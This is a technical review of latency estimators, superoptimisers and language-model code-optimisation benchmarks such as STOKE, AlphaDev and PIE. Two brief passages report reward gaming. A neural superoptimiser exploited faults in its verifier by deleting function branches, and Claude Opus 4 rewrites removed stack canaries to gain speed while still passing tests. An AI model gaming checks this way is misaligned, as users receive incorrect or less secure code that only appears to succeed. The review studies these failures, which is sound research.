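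Ritter and Hack compared the predictors, set for Haswell, on 10,000 random four-instruction blocks. Versions 9 and 13 of llvm-mca disagreed on 23% of the blocks, and some pairs of tools disagreed on more than half.

One cause of disagreement between the tools was memory dependencies. For two instructions that both add to the same memory location, uiCA predicted 12 cycles per repetition, Ithemal predicted 5.9, and version 13 of llvm-mca predicted only 2.1. uiCA correctly treated the additions as a single dependency chain. AnICA also found that Ithemal's prediction for a rotation, which shifts a number's bits around in a circle, changed with the register that held the number, while every other tool's prediction stayed the same.

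AnICA can also compare a predictor with measurements from a real processor. On an AMD Ryzen, llvm-mca predicted 100 cycles for a kind of bit shift that took 3, because LLVM's developers had given many complex instructions the same rough value. It predicted 0.3 cycles for an instruction that finds the highest 1 in a binary number, but the instruction took 4. LLVM's developers confirmed and fixed this and similar errors, which affected 72 forms of instruction.

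Such errors can go unnoticed in tests on BHive because compilers use a small part of the instruction set. Of the 2,940 instruction forms that Ritter and Hack tested, 68% do not occur in BHive, and 18% are enough to make up 99% of its blocks.

A search for fast code may try any instruction, and it keeps the candidates with the fewest predicted cycles, so it tends to select those whose cycle counts the predictor underestimates. Abel and Reineke explicitly assume that a compiler or a "reasonably competent, non-adversarial programmer" wrote the code, which isn't true of code generated by a search. On the Ryzen, for example, shifting a number by zero places causes a long delay if the next instruction reads the processor's status flags. llvm-mca predicted 1.04 cycles for such a pair, and the processor took 25.7. Compilers have little reason to produce a shift that does nothing, but a random search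 might well try one.

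## Superoptimisers that search against a latency estimate

A superoptimiser usually searches by repeatedly proposing a rewrite, testing whether it is equivalent to the original, estimating its latency, and accepting or rejecting it. The loop may run millions of times, so most superoptimisers use a quick estimate instead of measuring runtime.

### Searching from the shortest program up

*A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas et al., 2017) traces the idea of a superoptimiser to a 1979 paper by Fraser. Massalin introduced the name in 1987, with a program that tried instruction sequences from shortest to longest. It ran each sequence on test inputs and stopped at the first one whose results matched the original program's. The search uses length as a proxy for speed, and it needs no separate cost estimate because the first match is also the shortest.

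Massalin reported optimising sequences of up to 12 instructions, but only by limiting the search to 10–15 opcodes (kinds of instruction). With 15 opcodes, there are 15¹², or about 130 trillion, ways to fill 12 places, before choosing the registers. The 64-bit x86 instruction set has nearly 400 opcodes, which raises the number to about 10³¹.

### How STOKE scores a rewrite

STOKE avoids this explosion by searching at random. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, describe a program that makes one change at a time to a sequence of up to 50 instructions. Half of the changes replace an operand, such as a register. The others change an opcode, swap two instructions, or replace or delete a whole instruction. STOKE then calculates a cost, where lower is better:

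cost = error + *H*(rewrite) − *H*(original)

Here *H* is the latency sum of a piece of code. (The paper prints the two *H* terms the other way round, but a search that minimises cost needs this order.)

To calculate the error, STOKE runs the rewrite on 32 test inputs in an emulator and counts the output bits that differ from the original's. It adds penalties for faults such as reading forbidden memory. A correct value in the wrong register adds only a few points to the error, because such a rewrite is nearly right. If the error is zero, a theorem prover checks whether the two pieces of code agree on every possible input. When they don't, the prover supplies an input on which they differ, and STOKE adds it to the tests.

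Suppose the original program has a latency sum of 60. A correct rewrite with a sum of 45 has a cost of −15, and one with the same sum but two wrong bits has a cost of −13. The incorrect rewrite therefore scores better than the original, which has a cost of 0. STOKE allows this during the search because an incorrect program can be a step towards a correct, faster one, but it returns only rewrites that pass the correctness check.

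STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. It accepts a change that raises the cost with a probability of:

e^(−0.1 × increase in cost)

An increase of 1 has a 90% chance of acceptance, an increase of 10 a 37% chance, and an increase of 50 less than 1%. Without this randomness, the search would get stuck at the first program that no single change could improve.

An early version of STOKE rarely matched code written by experts, because small changes seldom lead from one algorithm to a completely different one. So Schkufza and colleagues split the search into two phases. The first starts from random instructions, ignores latency and looks only for correct programs. The second starts from the original program and any correct programs found in the first, and minimises the full cost function, including latency. Each phase runs for 30 minutes on a small cluster.

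### Why STOKE does not time every rewrite

Schkufza and colleagues considered compiling and timing each rewrite, but decided that running each one often enough to remove temporary disturbances would take too long. Their emulator could run almost 500,000 tests per second, enough to run all 32 tests on about 15,000 rewrites. Timing each rewrite for even one millisecond would reduce this to fewer than 1,000 rewrites per second, whereas adding up 50 instruction latencies takes almost no time.

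They compared the latency sum with measured runtimes for their benchmarks and for rewrites generated during the search. The two were highly correlated, except for some outliers with unusually high or low parallelism between micro-operations. A latency sum doesn't account for this parallelism, which is why it ranks code with one running total ahead of code with four. They considered the sum good enough for their benchmarks but expected some programs to need a better model. Their comparison mixes different programs, so part of the correlation probably comes from differences in size, as in COFFE.

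STOKE corrects some of these errors at the end of the search. It takes every rewrite whose cost is within 20% of the lowest, measures how long each takes to run, and returns the fastest. The latency sums for the versions with one running total and with four differ by only 0.3%, so a margin of this size would allow STOKE to time both and choose the faster. But STOKE never times a rewrite outside the margin, even if its instructions overlap enough to make it the fastest. The search may also have moved away from such code long before the final step.

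STOKE's best-known result is a faster version of a routine that multiplies large numbers in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The compiler gcc implemented the routine with four 64-bit multiplications and combined the results, while STOKE found a version that uses a single wider multiplication. STOKE's version is 16 lines shorter than gcc's most optimised code, 1.6 times as fast, and slightly faster than experts' handwritten assembly. The latency sum didn't need to be precise here, because almost any estimate would favour removing three multiplications.

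### A neural superoptimiser without a hardware check

In *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs* (2021), Shypula, Yin and colleagues trained a neural network to write optimised assembly code directly. They compiled 25,141 C functions from GitHub with and without optimisation, and the network first learned to turn the unoptimised code into gcc's optimised version. It then generated its own versions. Whenever one passed the equivalence checks and had a lower estimated latency than gcc's, that version replaced gcc's as the training example. Shypula later led the PIE project, which timed programs in gem5.

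The cost was the sum of two latency estimates. One is STOKE's *H*, which counts the latency of every instruction in the function once. The other adds up the latencies of the instructions executed on randomly generated tests, so an instruction in a loop counts each time it runs. Both use latencies that STOKE's developers had measured on Intel's Haswell processors. For example, a function might have a loop whose instructions add up to 10 cycles, plus 20 cycles of other code. If the loop runs 100 times, the estimates are 30 and 1,020 cycles, and the cost is 1,050.

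Counting executed instructions makes the cost more realistic for loops. Adding *H* penalises redundant code that never runs, but deleting such code then lowers the cost without saving any time.

The network generated ten versions of each function in the test set, and the researchers kept the best. For 8.3% of the 3,129 functions, this version passed the automatic correctness checks and had a lower estimated latency than gcc's. The figure fell to 5.9%, or about 185 functions, after the researchers read these versions and rejected the incorrect ones. The network had learned to exploit faults in the verification software, mostly by deleting one branch of a function.

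Shypula and colleagues report no running times on hardware, so the 5.9% is the share of functions with a lower latency estimate, and these may not all run faster. In one of their examples, a function called popEntry subtracts one from a number in memory and then uses the result to calculate an address. The code from gcc loads the number into a register, subtracts one, stores the result and calculates the address from the copy in the register. The network's version subtracts one directly in memory and then loads the result back, which takes two fewer instructions. But the load has to wait for the subtraction and the write to memory, and the address calculation has to wait for the load. The shorter version could therefore be slower on a real processor, but a latency sum doesn't account for these waits.

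### Souper's weighted count and Minotaur's micro-operations

Souper and Minotaur improve LLVM's intermediate code. Sasnauskas and colleagues' Souper uses a solver to look for a replacement with no new instructions, then one new instruction, and so on. It ranks replacements by instruction count, with extra weight for slow instructions such as division. The researchers found it difficult to improve on this measure. LLVM turns intermediate code into machine instructions later, so Souper cannot determine how long its replacements will take to run. LLVM also has unwritten conventions that favour some forms of code, and it may convert a shorter replacement back into the longer original.

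For their speed tests, Sasnauskas and colleagues allowed Souper to replace calculations only with constants, a change that should almost always help. Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, became 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower when built with Souper. Of twelve SPEC programs, five became faster and seven slower, and the overall score fell from 36.3 to 36.0. The group could not explain the slowdowns but suspected interactions with LLVM's other optimisations.

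Later compilation can turn a saving in instructions into an increase. In *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode*, Cabrera Arteaga, Donde and colleagues (2020) applied Souper to programs compiled for WebAssembly, a portable instruction format for web browsers. In one program, Souper made four replacements that its cost function rated as improvements, but the final code grew from 875 to 903 instructions.

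*Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2023) is a superoptimiser designed mainly to improve vector code. It generates possible replacements for a small fragment of a program, proves which are correct, compiles those to machine code and then estimates their costs with llvm-mca. It applies a replacement only if its estimated cost is lower than that of the original and every other candidate.

Liu and colleagues' superoptimiser compares candidates by llvm-mca's count of micro-operations rather than its predicted cycles. In extensive experiments, they found that the count was a better guide to performance for their purposes. This fits Abel and Reineke's finding that a formula based mainly on instruction counts ordered blocks almost as well as llvm-mca's cycle predictions. A cycle prediction may also be less useful for a code fragment, because the fragment's speed depends on which of its results the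 surrounding program is waiting for.

One loop in the compression program gzip, for example, replaces full stops in a file name with underscores. LLVM's vector version reverses 32 characters, finds the full stops and reverses the result back. Minotaur removed both unnecessary reversals, which cut the fragment from 13 micro-operations to 3.

Liu and colleagues measured the improvement on real processors, with automatic frequency boosts switched off:

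| Benchmark | Mean speedup, Intel Cascade Lake | Mean speedup, AMD Zen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GMP (arithmetic on large numbers) | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| libYUV (image processing) | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| SPEC CPU 2017 | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The averages include some slowdowns. Of libYUV's 2,532 test programs, 148 (about 6%) became slower on the Intel processor and 188 (about 7%) on the AMD one, although Minotaur had predicted a saving for every replacement it made. Liu and colleagues explain that Minotaur evaluates each replacement separately, without accounting for how replacements affect each other. They also acknowledge that llvm-mca can mispredict performance, although they consider it generally more accurate than a weighted count like Souper's. Some of the smaller slowdowns could be timing noise.

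Minotaur had better results than Souper, but they do not show how much Minotaur's cost estimate contributed. Souper does not handle vector instructions, which produced about three quarters of Minotaur's speedup in a separate test, and the two groups used different benchmarks.

### Length and time in AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev, a reinforcement learning system from DeepMind, builds short routines one assembly instruction at a time. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) optimised some routines for code length and others for measured time. They used length for routines that sort exactly three, four or five numbers. These routines contain no branches, so the processor executes every instruction once and code length equals the executed instruction count.

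They switched to measured time for "variable" sorts, which handle any input up to a maximum size and need branches to do so. They also used measured time for a contest problem and for VarInt, a routine that decodes numbers in a Google data format.

The group generated correct programs of different lengths for each sorting task and timed them to find out where length was a reliable proxy for runtime. COFFE lacks this comparison between solutions to the same problem.

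| Task | Correlation of length with time | Objective | AlphaDev | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 1.00 | Length | 17 instructions | 18 instructions |
| Sort 4 | 1.00 | Length | 28 instructions | 28 instructions |
| Sort 5 | 0.98 | Length | 42 instructions | 46 instructions |
| Sort up to 3 | 0.65 | Measured time | 236,498 cycles | 246,040 cycles |
| Sort up to 4 | −0.02 | Measured time | 279,339 cycles | 294,963 cycles |
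| Sort up to 5 | −0.68 | Measured time | 312,079 cycles | 331,198 cycles |

Program length predicted running time almost perfectly for programs without branches. It was useless as a predictor for programs that sort up to four numbers, and among those that sort up to five, shorter programs tended to be slower. Only part of a branching program runs on any given input, so its length is a poor measure of how much work it does. A program can also save space by sharing code between input sizes, but the extra jumps may take more time.

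The contest problem gave a similar result for a different reason. Mankowitz and colleagues report that AlphaDev's program took about 12% less time than the human one, even though it had 29 instructions instead of 13. It had replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

AlphaDev could optimise measured time because it timed less than 0.002% of the programs it generated. A neural network trained on those measurements predicted the time of the rest. For each measurement, a hardware counter recorded the clock cycles a program took to sort 10,000 random inputs. Counting cycles removes most of the effect of changes in clock frequency. The researchers used the fifth percentile of repeated measurements because most disturbances only make a program slower.

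Mankowitz and colleagues also built a random search modelled on STOKE. Timing a program after every change would have been too slow, so the search minimised length and timed the correct programs only at the end. On the variable sorts, it found slower programs than AlphaDev, even when it started from a nearly optimal one. Minimising length instead of runtime may not be the only reason, since they also found that the random search explored a narrower range of programs.

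When the group translated its routines into C++ for LLVM's standard library, it chose a 43-instruction version over the 42-instruction one even for sorting exactly five numbers, because the longer version led to more efficient C++ code.

### A longer sort that ran faster

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. Neri (2023) replied with *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, which compares it with a simple C++ routine that compilers turn into 18 instructions. In an online test with clang, the C++ routine took 260,922 nanoseconds to sort 32,768 sets of three numbers, and AlphaDev's took 272,347. Both figures include 75,740 nanoseconds spent looping through the test cases. Without this overhead, the 17-instruction routine took 6% longer than the 18-instruction one.

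AlphaDev's routine was also slower in five other tests, which matters because a 6% difference in one online run could easily be noise. It took 24% longer in an online run with gcc and between 7% and 29% longer in four offline tests, which used two compilers on an AMD and an Intel processor. Neri does not report how much the times varied between repeated runs, and the clang tests used an older version of clang than the one that produced 18 instructions.

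The compiler inserts AlphaDev's assembly routine unchanged but can rearrange the C++ routine to suit the surrounding loop, which may explain part of the difference in runtime. The near-perfect correlation between length and time came from programs that one search had generated, and it evidently does not hold for all code that performs the same task.

Neri also disproved a claim in the AlphaDev paper that no program can sort three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions. One counterexample has 15 instructions and no branches, and the other has 14 but contains a loop. Tracing the looping program's code shows that it executes 10 instructions if the largest number is already last and 20 otherwise, so it can execute more instructions than AlphaDev's program despite being shorter.

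### Language models scored by the clock

*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to rewrite assembly, using measured time as the reward. The model receives a C program and gcc's most optimised assembly for it, and tries to write a faster version. The programs average 130 lines and include loops, while earlier collections for superoptimisers contained loop-free pieces of at most 15 instructions. Existing equivalence checkers cannot handle such programs, so *SuperCoder* used tests to check correctness.

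A rewrite that fails any test receives zero reward, and a correct one receives a reward equal to its measured speedup. Hyperfine ran each program three times as a warm-up, then averaged ten timed runs. Training raised the share of correct rewrites from 61.4% to 95.0% and the average speedup from 1.10× to 1.46×.

Wei and colleagues count incorrect and slower rewrites as 1×, since a user could keep gcc's version. Noise can therefore only raise the average. An unchanged copy that happens to run 5% faster counts as 1.05×, but one that runs 5% slower still counts as 1×. Noise is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because about three quarters of the programs reached at least 1.17×. It could have a larger effect on the 1.93× average from choosing the fastest of eight rewrites.

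Other projects also score language models by measured runtime, but on different kinds of code. CUDA-L1 and Kevin, two 2025 projects that Wei and colleagues mention, train models to speed up code for graphics processors. *RLPF* and a project by Chambon and colleagues, both from 2026, train models to write faster source code. Models that choose a compiler's settings or the order of its optimisations more often optimise for a low instruction count or small code size, as Compiler-R1 does.

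Timing real runs avoids the errors of a latency estimate, but a program can still become faster in ways its users may not want. Wei and colleagues examined rewrites by Claude Opus 4, the best of the existing models they tested. Some of the rewrites removed stack canaries, values that a program checks to detect if its memory has been overwritten. Without the check, the program runs faster and still passes ordinary tests, but it loses a protection against attacks.

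## Training language models on human edits timed in gem5

SuperCoder's reward was based on measured runtime. For PIE (performance-improving edits), Shypula and colleagues instead timed programs in the gem5 simulator, after the test in which identical programs appeared to differ in speed. PIE provides human edits for training and a benchmark that scores rewritten programs by simulated time. Its programs are C++ source code, so a model can replace a whole algorithm, which a superoptimiser working on a short run of instructions cannot do.

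### From contest submissions to training pairs

CodeNet, the archive behind PIE, often holds several attempts by one programmer at the same problem. Shypula and colleagues took the C++ attempts, dropped those the contest's judging system had rejected, and sorted the rest by date. They paired each program with every later one by the same person and kept the pairs in which the later program took more than 10% less time.

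Suppose a programmer's four accepted submissions take 100, 95, 60 and 30 milliseconds. Five of the six possible pairs pass the test, and the pair that fails is 100 and 95, where the improvement is too small. The 60-millisecond program is the faster program in two pairs and the slower one in a third, so a model would learn both to write it and to improve on it.

CodeNet has only about four tests per problem. The researchers added tests a language model had generated for AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system, and removed a few that took more than two minutes to simulate, a limit that favours small inputs. The final benchmark has a median of 104 tests per problem. They compiled every program with gcc at optimisation level O3, so any speedup is in addition to the compiler's own optimisations, and timed it on gem5's model of an Intel Skylake processor. Labelling the whole collection took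 42.8 million simulations.

The training set has 77,967 pairs from 1,474 problems, the validation set has 2,544 pairs from 77 problems, and the test set has 978 pairs from 41 problems. No problem appears in more than one set, so a model cannot score well by remembering a solution from training.

These sets contain less variety than their size suggests. Di Menna, Traini and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Execution-Aware Language Models for Code Optimization*, counted 21,713 distinct slow programs in the training set, each appearing in 3.6 pairs on average. The test set averages 24 programs per problem, and some problems have far more than others. A model that finds one good optimisation for a problem with many test programs therefore gets credit for it many times.

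### How simulated time enters the training

Fine-tuning on PIE trains a model to write the faster program of a pair when given the slower one. Simulated time is used only to select the training pairs and is not part of the training objective, so a pair with a 12% improvement counts as much as one with a fiftyfold improvement.

Shypula and colleagues tried three ways to give large improvements more influence. One was to train only on the pairs with the highest speedups, with at most four per problem, which left a "high-quality" subset of 4,085 pairs.

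Another method was to keep all the pairs but tag the faster program in each one from "1/10" to "10/10". If a problem has 200 optimised solutions, the fastest 20 get the tag "10/10", the next 20 get "9/10", and so on. The model learns what programs at each level look like. At test time, the prompt always includes the tag "10/10".

"Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits" also describes a method for generating new training examples, called self-play. GPT-3.5 wrote programs for invented problems, and 3,314 of these behaved differently from each other and from everything in PIE. A copy of GPT-3.5 already fine-tuned on PIE then tried to speed them up. The researchers kept 1,485 pairs in which the new version was at least five times as fast in gem5.

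After training, the researchers use simulated time once more to choose the fastest correct version out of eight. Because gem5's times are repeatable, lucky runs don't affect this choice, but it still favours versions whose running time the simulator underestimates.

### The three metrics

PIE reports the share of programs that are correct, the share that are optimised, and the mean speedup. A rewritten program is correct if it passes every test, and it counts as optimised if it is also at least 10% faster than the original. An incorrect or slower program counts as a speedup of 1.0×, so for *N* test programs:

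mean speedup = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*N) ÷ *N*

Here *s* is the speedup counted for each program. SuperCoder's developers also count failures as 1×. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization*, defend the rule with the same argument, that a user could keep the original program. This is reasonable if the user's tests are good enough to reveal the failure.

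The rule can hide what a model is doing. Di Menna and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, CodeT5+, on PIE. Only 18.75% of its programs were correct, but those ran 5.2 times as fast on average. The mean speedup was therefore:

0.1875 × 5.2 + 0.8125 × 1 = 1.79×

They then tried to teach the model how programs behave when they run, for example which lines a given input reaches. None of the twelve resulting models was significantly better than the original. One averaged a 6.22× speedup on the programs it got right, but it got fewer right than the original did, so its overall mean speedup was slightly lower, at 1.76×.

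A few very large speedups can also dominate the mean. If a model makes one program in ten 50 times as fast and does not change the speed of the others, its mean speedup is 5.9×, compared with 2× for a model that doubles the speed of every program.

### The results of 2023

The table gives the main results from the original paper. CodeLlama 13B is an open model with 13 billion parameters. Newer models have long since outperformed all three models.

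| Model and method | Speedup, one sample | Speedup, best of eight | Optimised, best of eight | Correct, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instruction only | 1.15× | 1.31× | 21.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4, four similar pairs in the prompt | 2.53× | 3.93× | 76.1% | 95.7% |
| CodeLlama 13B, all pairs | 1.52× | 2.71× | 43.8% | 75.5% |
| CodeLlama 13B, high-quality pairs | 1.43× | 3.43× | 47.8% | 85.1% |
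| CodeLlama 13B, all pairs with tags | 2.95× | 5.65× | 66.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5, high-quality pairs | 2.70× | 6.74× | 86.7% | 95.4% |
| GPT-3.5, high-quality and self-play pairs | 3.02× | 6.86× | 87.6% | 95.1% |

Training CodeLlama on tagged pairs doubled its best-of-eight speedup compared with training on the same pairs without tags, but fewer of its programs were correct. Asking only for "10/10" seems to narrow the range of programs the model writes. With six samples per program from a smaller tagged model, 60.0% of programs had a correct version when every request was for "10/10", and 64.4% did when the requests were split between 10, 9 and 8.

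Self-play added little with eight samples but more with one. The one-sample gain was not just an effect of having more data, since adding a similar number of ordinary PIE pairs instead gave worse one-sample results.

The human edits in the test set have a mean speedup of 3.66×. GPT-3.5 reached 6.86× with eight attempts but only 3.02× with one. The human mean also excludes failed attempts, because these never became pairs.

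Shypula and colleagues also compared the fastest generated program for each problem with the fastest human one. They drew about 40 samples for every test program, 39,129 in all. The fastest samples gave a mean speedup of 9.64×, and the fastest of 118,841 accepted human submissions gave 9.56×.

This comparison is narrow. The difference is less than 1%, far smaller than gem5's known errors, and it rests on 41 problems. The contestants were writing for a judging system on other hardware, and many had no reason to keep improving a program once the system accepted it. The researchers, by contrast, chose the model's programs with the same simulator that scored them. Some of the model's gains also came from shrinking arrays. When both sides have thousands of attempts at a simple problem, both will probably find the best algorithm, and any remaining difference is likely to come from details such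 as how the program reads its input.

### What the model changed

Shypula and colleagues read 120 randomly chosen edits by their best model and sorted the changes into four groups to find out where the speedups came from.

| Type of change | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 34% | Replacing recursion with a table of stored results, or a loop with a formula |
| Input and output | 26% | Replacing C++'s `cin` and `cout` with C's `scanf` and `printf` |
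| Data structures | 21% | Replacing resizable vectors with fixed arrays |
| Other | 19% | Removing unneeded initialisation, replacing a calculation with a constant |

In one algorithmic edit, the original program sorted two lists to find the largest number in one and the smallest in the other. The model's version kept track of both while reading the input, so it needed no sorting. In another, the original searched for a number *x* by counting up from minus one million, then printed the numbers around it. The model's version started printing at the first of those numbers, without searching.

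Some edits are harder to classify. One program calculated the factorials of all numbers up to about 100,000 and then printed the one requested. The model's version stopped at the requested number. This removes nearly all the work for an input of 10 but almost none for an input of 100,000, so the speedup depends on which inputs the tests contain.

The shares are based on the number of changes, so they do not show how much each group contributed to the mean speedup. In a sample of 20 edits from their own experiments, Ye and colleagues found that four kinds of global change, such as a new algorithm or data structure, had average simulated speedups between 5.1× and 15.4×. Three kinds of local change, such as unrolling a loop, averaged between 1.8× and 3.3×. If GPT-3.5's edits were similar, algorithmic changes would have accounted for most of its mean speedup, even though they were only a third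 of the changes.

Among the programs that the model failed to optimise, 57% compiled but gave a wrong answer, 13% did not compile, and the remaining 30% were correct but slower, equally fast, or less than 10% faster.

### Better pairs from the same archive

Programmers who revise their own work tend to keep their original approach. Ye and colleagues therefore pooled everyone's solutions to each problem and ordered them by running time, so that one person's slow program could have another person's fast program as its target. To keep the comparison with PIE fair, they used the same number of pairs per problem, choosing those with the highest speedups.

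They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model, on each dataset and tested it on PIE's 978 programs. When trained on pairs from single programmers, the model reached a speedup of 2.95× with one sample and 4.11× with eight. When trained on pairs drawn across programmers, it reached 5.22× and 7.22×. The share of correct programs with one sample also rose, from 46.5% to 61.6%.

These pairs differ from PIE's in two ways, because they cross between programmers and have unusually high speedups. The group separated the two effects with a smaller model:

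| Training pairs | Speedup, one sample | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Same programmer (PIE) | 2.80× | 27.0% |
| Across programmers, chosen at random | 4.56× | 49.6% |
| Across programmers, highest speedups | 4.73× | 54.8% |

Most of the gain came from pairing solutions by different programmers. Two people's solutions probably differ more in speed than two versions by one person, so even the random pairs may contain larger speedups than PIE's. The experiment does not show whether the variety of ideas or the size of the speedups mattered more.

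A further test suggests that training on larger structural changes helps. Ye and colleagues counted the alterations needed to turn the slow program's map of loops and branches into the fast program's. Training on the 40% of pairs with the largest differences gave a 4.48× speedup, compared with 3.75× for the 40% with the smallest differences and 4.11× for a random 40%.

They also repeated the main experiment in Python, measuring time with a profiler because they could not use gem5. Pairs across programmers again did better, at 5.35× compared with 3.12×, so the advantage is unlikely to be caused by the simulator.

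Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *PerfCoder*, also criticised PIE for a different reason, which is that many of its targets are intermediate versions that the programmers later improved. They used only each programmer's last submission as a target, unless it took more than twice as long as the best known solution to the problem, in which case they used that solution. This reduced the training set to 30,649 pairs.

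They then had a language model describe the optimisation in each pair and assign it to one of 15 categories. Techniques such as loop unrolling outnumbered more important ones, so the group selected 5,000 pairs that covered the categories more evenly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to write the strategy first and then the code reached a 2.50× speedup with one sample. It reached 2.09× when trained without the balancing and 2.11× when trained without the written strategies. The same base model trained on PIE's high-quality pairs reached 1.98×.

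### Showing examples to stronger models

Newer models can use PIE's pairs without fine-tuning. *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* (Anupam, Shypula and Bastani, 2025) describes a method in which a language model first summarises the slow program's algorithm in one sentence. The system finds the eight training programs with the most similar summaries and asks the model for one rewrite based on each program's pair. It times the rewrites in gem5, keeps the fastest correct program, and repeats the process on it. After four rounds, it has tried 32 programs.

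Retrieving examples by the similarity of their summaries works better than retrieving them by the similarity of their code. With GPT-4o, the full method, which matches summaries, reached a speedup of 8.03×, while a version that matched code reached 5.84×. Programs with the same variable names and the same kind of loop can still be slow for different reasons.

In *ECO*, Kim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) try to address those reasons directly. They had a model turn each of PIE's high-quality pairs into a short explanation of what made the slow version slow. For a new program, their system retrieves explanations that match the program's likely problems and applies fixed rules, for example to detect a recursive function that keeps recalculating the same results. The prompt contains both kinds of advice.

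Yang, Lu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to give such advice. It writes only a plan, which a larger model follows. In reinforcement learning, the planner receives a reward of −100 if the final program does not compile, −1 if it is slower, and the square of the speedup if it is faster. A 2× speedup earns 4 points and a 10× speedup earns 100, so the reward strongly favours large improvements.

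The next table compares all three methods with a plain instruction to make the program faster.

| Method | Model | Samples | Instruction only | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented search | GPT-4o | 32 | 2.31× | 8.03× |
| Retrieval-augmented search | Qwen3-Coder | 32 | 1.73× | 8.70× |
| Retrieval-augmented search | DeepSeek 3.2 | 32 | 2.89× | 9.18× |
| ECO | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5 | 1.44× | 3.26× |
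| ECO | o4-mini | 5 | 1.99× | 7.81× |
| PerfCoder planner | GPT-5 | 1 | 1.96× | 4.82× |

Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because the number of samples and the test programs differ between methods. Kim and colleagues, for instance, chose 255 programs to even out the number per problem. Anupam and colleagues timed each program on only five tests, so their 9.18× is not directly comparable with the 9.56× for the best human submissions.

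In every row, the model could write much faster programs than it did when simply asked. GPT-5 gives the clearest case. Alone, it optimised 53.3% of programs for a mean speedup of 1.96×. If the other programs count as 1×, the optimised ones averaged about:

1 + 0.96 ÷ 0.533 = 2.8×

With the planner, GPT-5 optimised 79.9% of programs, and the same calculation gives an average of 5.8× for those. It therefore succeeded more often and made larger improvements when it did, even though the planner is a tiny model that could not have written most of these programs itself. A plausible explanation is that GPT-5 already knew the techniques and used the plan to choose which ones to try.

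ECO also helped on problems from outside PIE, raising o4-mini's speedup from 1.41× to 4.55× on 300 programs from Codeforces, another contest site. With a 3-billion-parameter model, however, it lowered the share of correct PIE programs from 55% to 38%, because the model was too weak to apply the advice reliably.

Work in 2026 has used PIE more as a testing ground than as a source of examples. *MaxCode* (Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) adds written criticism and a record of the best speedup so far to a search over rewrites. On 100 PIE programs chosen for variety, the median speedup was 1.32× for the best of 64 ordinary attempts, 1.42× for an existing search method and 1.74× for MaxCode. These figures are much lower than the means in other papers, partly because the size of the largest speedups does not affect a median. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discards the human improvements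 and trains a model to find faster versions from PIE's slow programs alone.

### Algorithms and constant factors

A better algorithm makes the work grow more slowly as the input gets larger. A constant-factor improvement, such as a faster way to print a number, makes each step faster but leaves that growth unchanged. Both improve PIE's score, but the score is a much more reliable measure of algorithmic improvements than of constant-factor ones.

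Simulation error matters more for small speedups than for large ones. Suppose gem5's errors on the old and new versions differ enough to inflate the speedup by 8.6%. An algorithm that is really 15 times as fast then appears to be 16.3 times as fast, which doesn't change what a model learns. But a change from vectors to arrays that really gives a 1.05× speedup appears to give 1.14×. PIE would count it as an optimisation, and as a training pair it would teach the model to make that change elsewhere. The simulated score also doesn't show whether the change helps on another processor or with another version of the C++ library.

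Small inputs also understate the value of better algorithms. Suppose a program takes 1 millisecond to start and read its input, and then *n*² nanoseconds to process *n* numbers. A better algorithm processes them in only 10*n* nanoseconds.

| Input size | Old program | Better algorithm | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 ms | 1.01 ms | 2× |
| 100,000 | 10 s | 2 ms | 5,000× |

Suppose an edit keeps the old algorithm but halves the time spent starting up and reading input. On the small input, the speedup is 1.33×, not much less than the speedup from the better algorithm. On the large input, the edit makes no noticeable difference. A training set based on small inputs will therefore contain many pairs whose speedup comes mainly from faster input and output.

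PIE seems to contain many such pairs. When Ye and colleagues sorted 100 of them by hand, only a minority involved global changes to the algorithm, compared with a majority of pairs drawn from different programmers. Kim and colleagues applied their fixed rules to PIE's test programs and found that most of the detected problems were in the use of libraries, chiefly for input and output, though inefficient algorithms were also common.

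These edits affect the two headline metrics differently. Switching from `cin` to `scanf` can lift a program over the 10% threshold, so a model that always does this could optimise a large share of programs with a modest mean speedup. A high mean requires some very large improvements, which nearly always come from better algorithms. Neither metric shows how much of a model's score comes from faster input and output, but a researcher could measure this by giving the old and new programs the same input and output routines before timing them.

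The algorithmic lessons are also the most likely to hold on real hardware, but a model can learn only a limited range of them from contest programs, which are short, self-contained solutions to stated problems. *CppPerf* (2026) collects 347 changes that made real C++ projects faster, 39% of which affect more than one file. OpenHands, a software agent based on a language model, produced a change equivalent to the developers' own in only 13.5% of cases. This test is stricter than PIE's, since a different change might have been just as fast, but the agent also had to find the slow code in a large project, which PIE's format does not require.

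## Fitting code to one simulated processor

PIE measures all its speedups on one simulated processor with fixed cache sizes, instruction timings and memory. An edit that makes a program faster there can make it slower on a processor with different settings, even if gem5 simulates both perfectly.

Suppose a program repeatedly needs a value that it can either look up in a 40-kilobyte table or calculate in 5 cycles. It reads the table at random positions and has to wait for each value before it can continue. A processor with a 32 KB first-level data cache can hold about 80% of the table, so 80% of the reads take 4 cycles. The others come from the second-level cache and take 14 cycles. The average is:

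0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 14 = 6 cycles

A 48 KB cache holds the whole table, so every read takes 4 cycles.

| | 32 KB cache | 48 KB cache |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the value | 6 cycles | 4 cycles |
| Calculating the value | 5 cycles | 5 cycles |
| Speedup from switching to the calculation | 1.20× | 0.80× |

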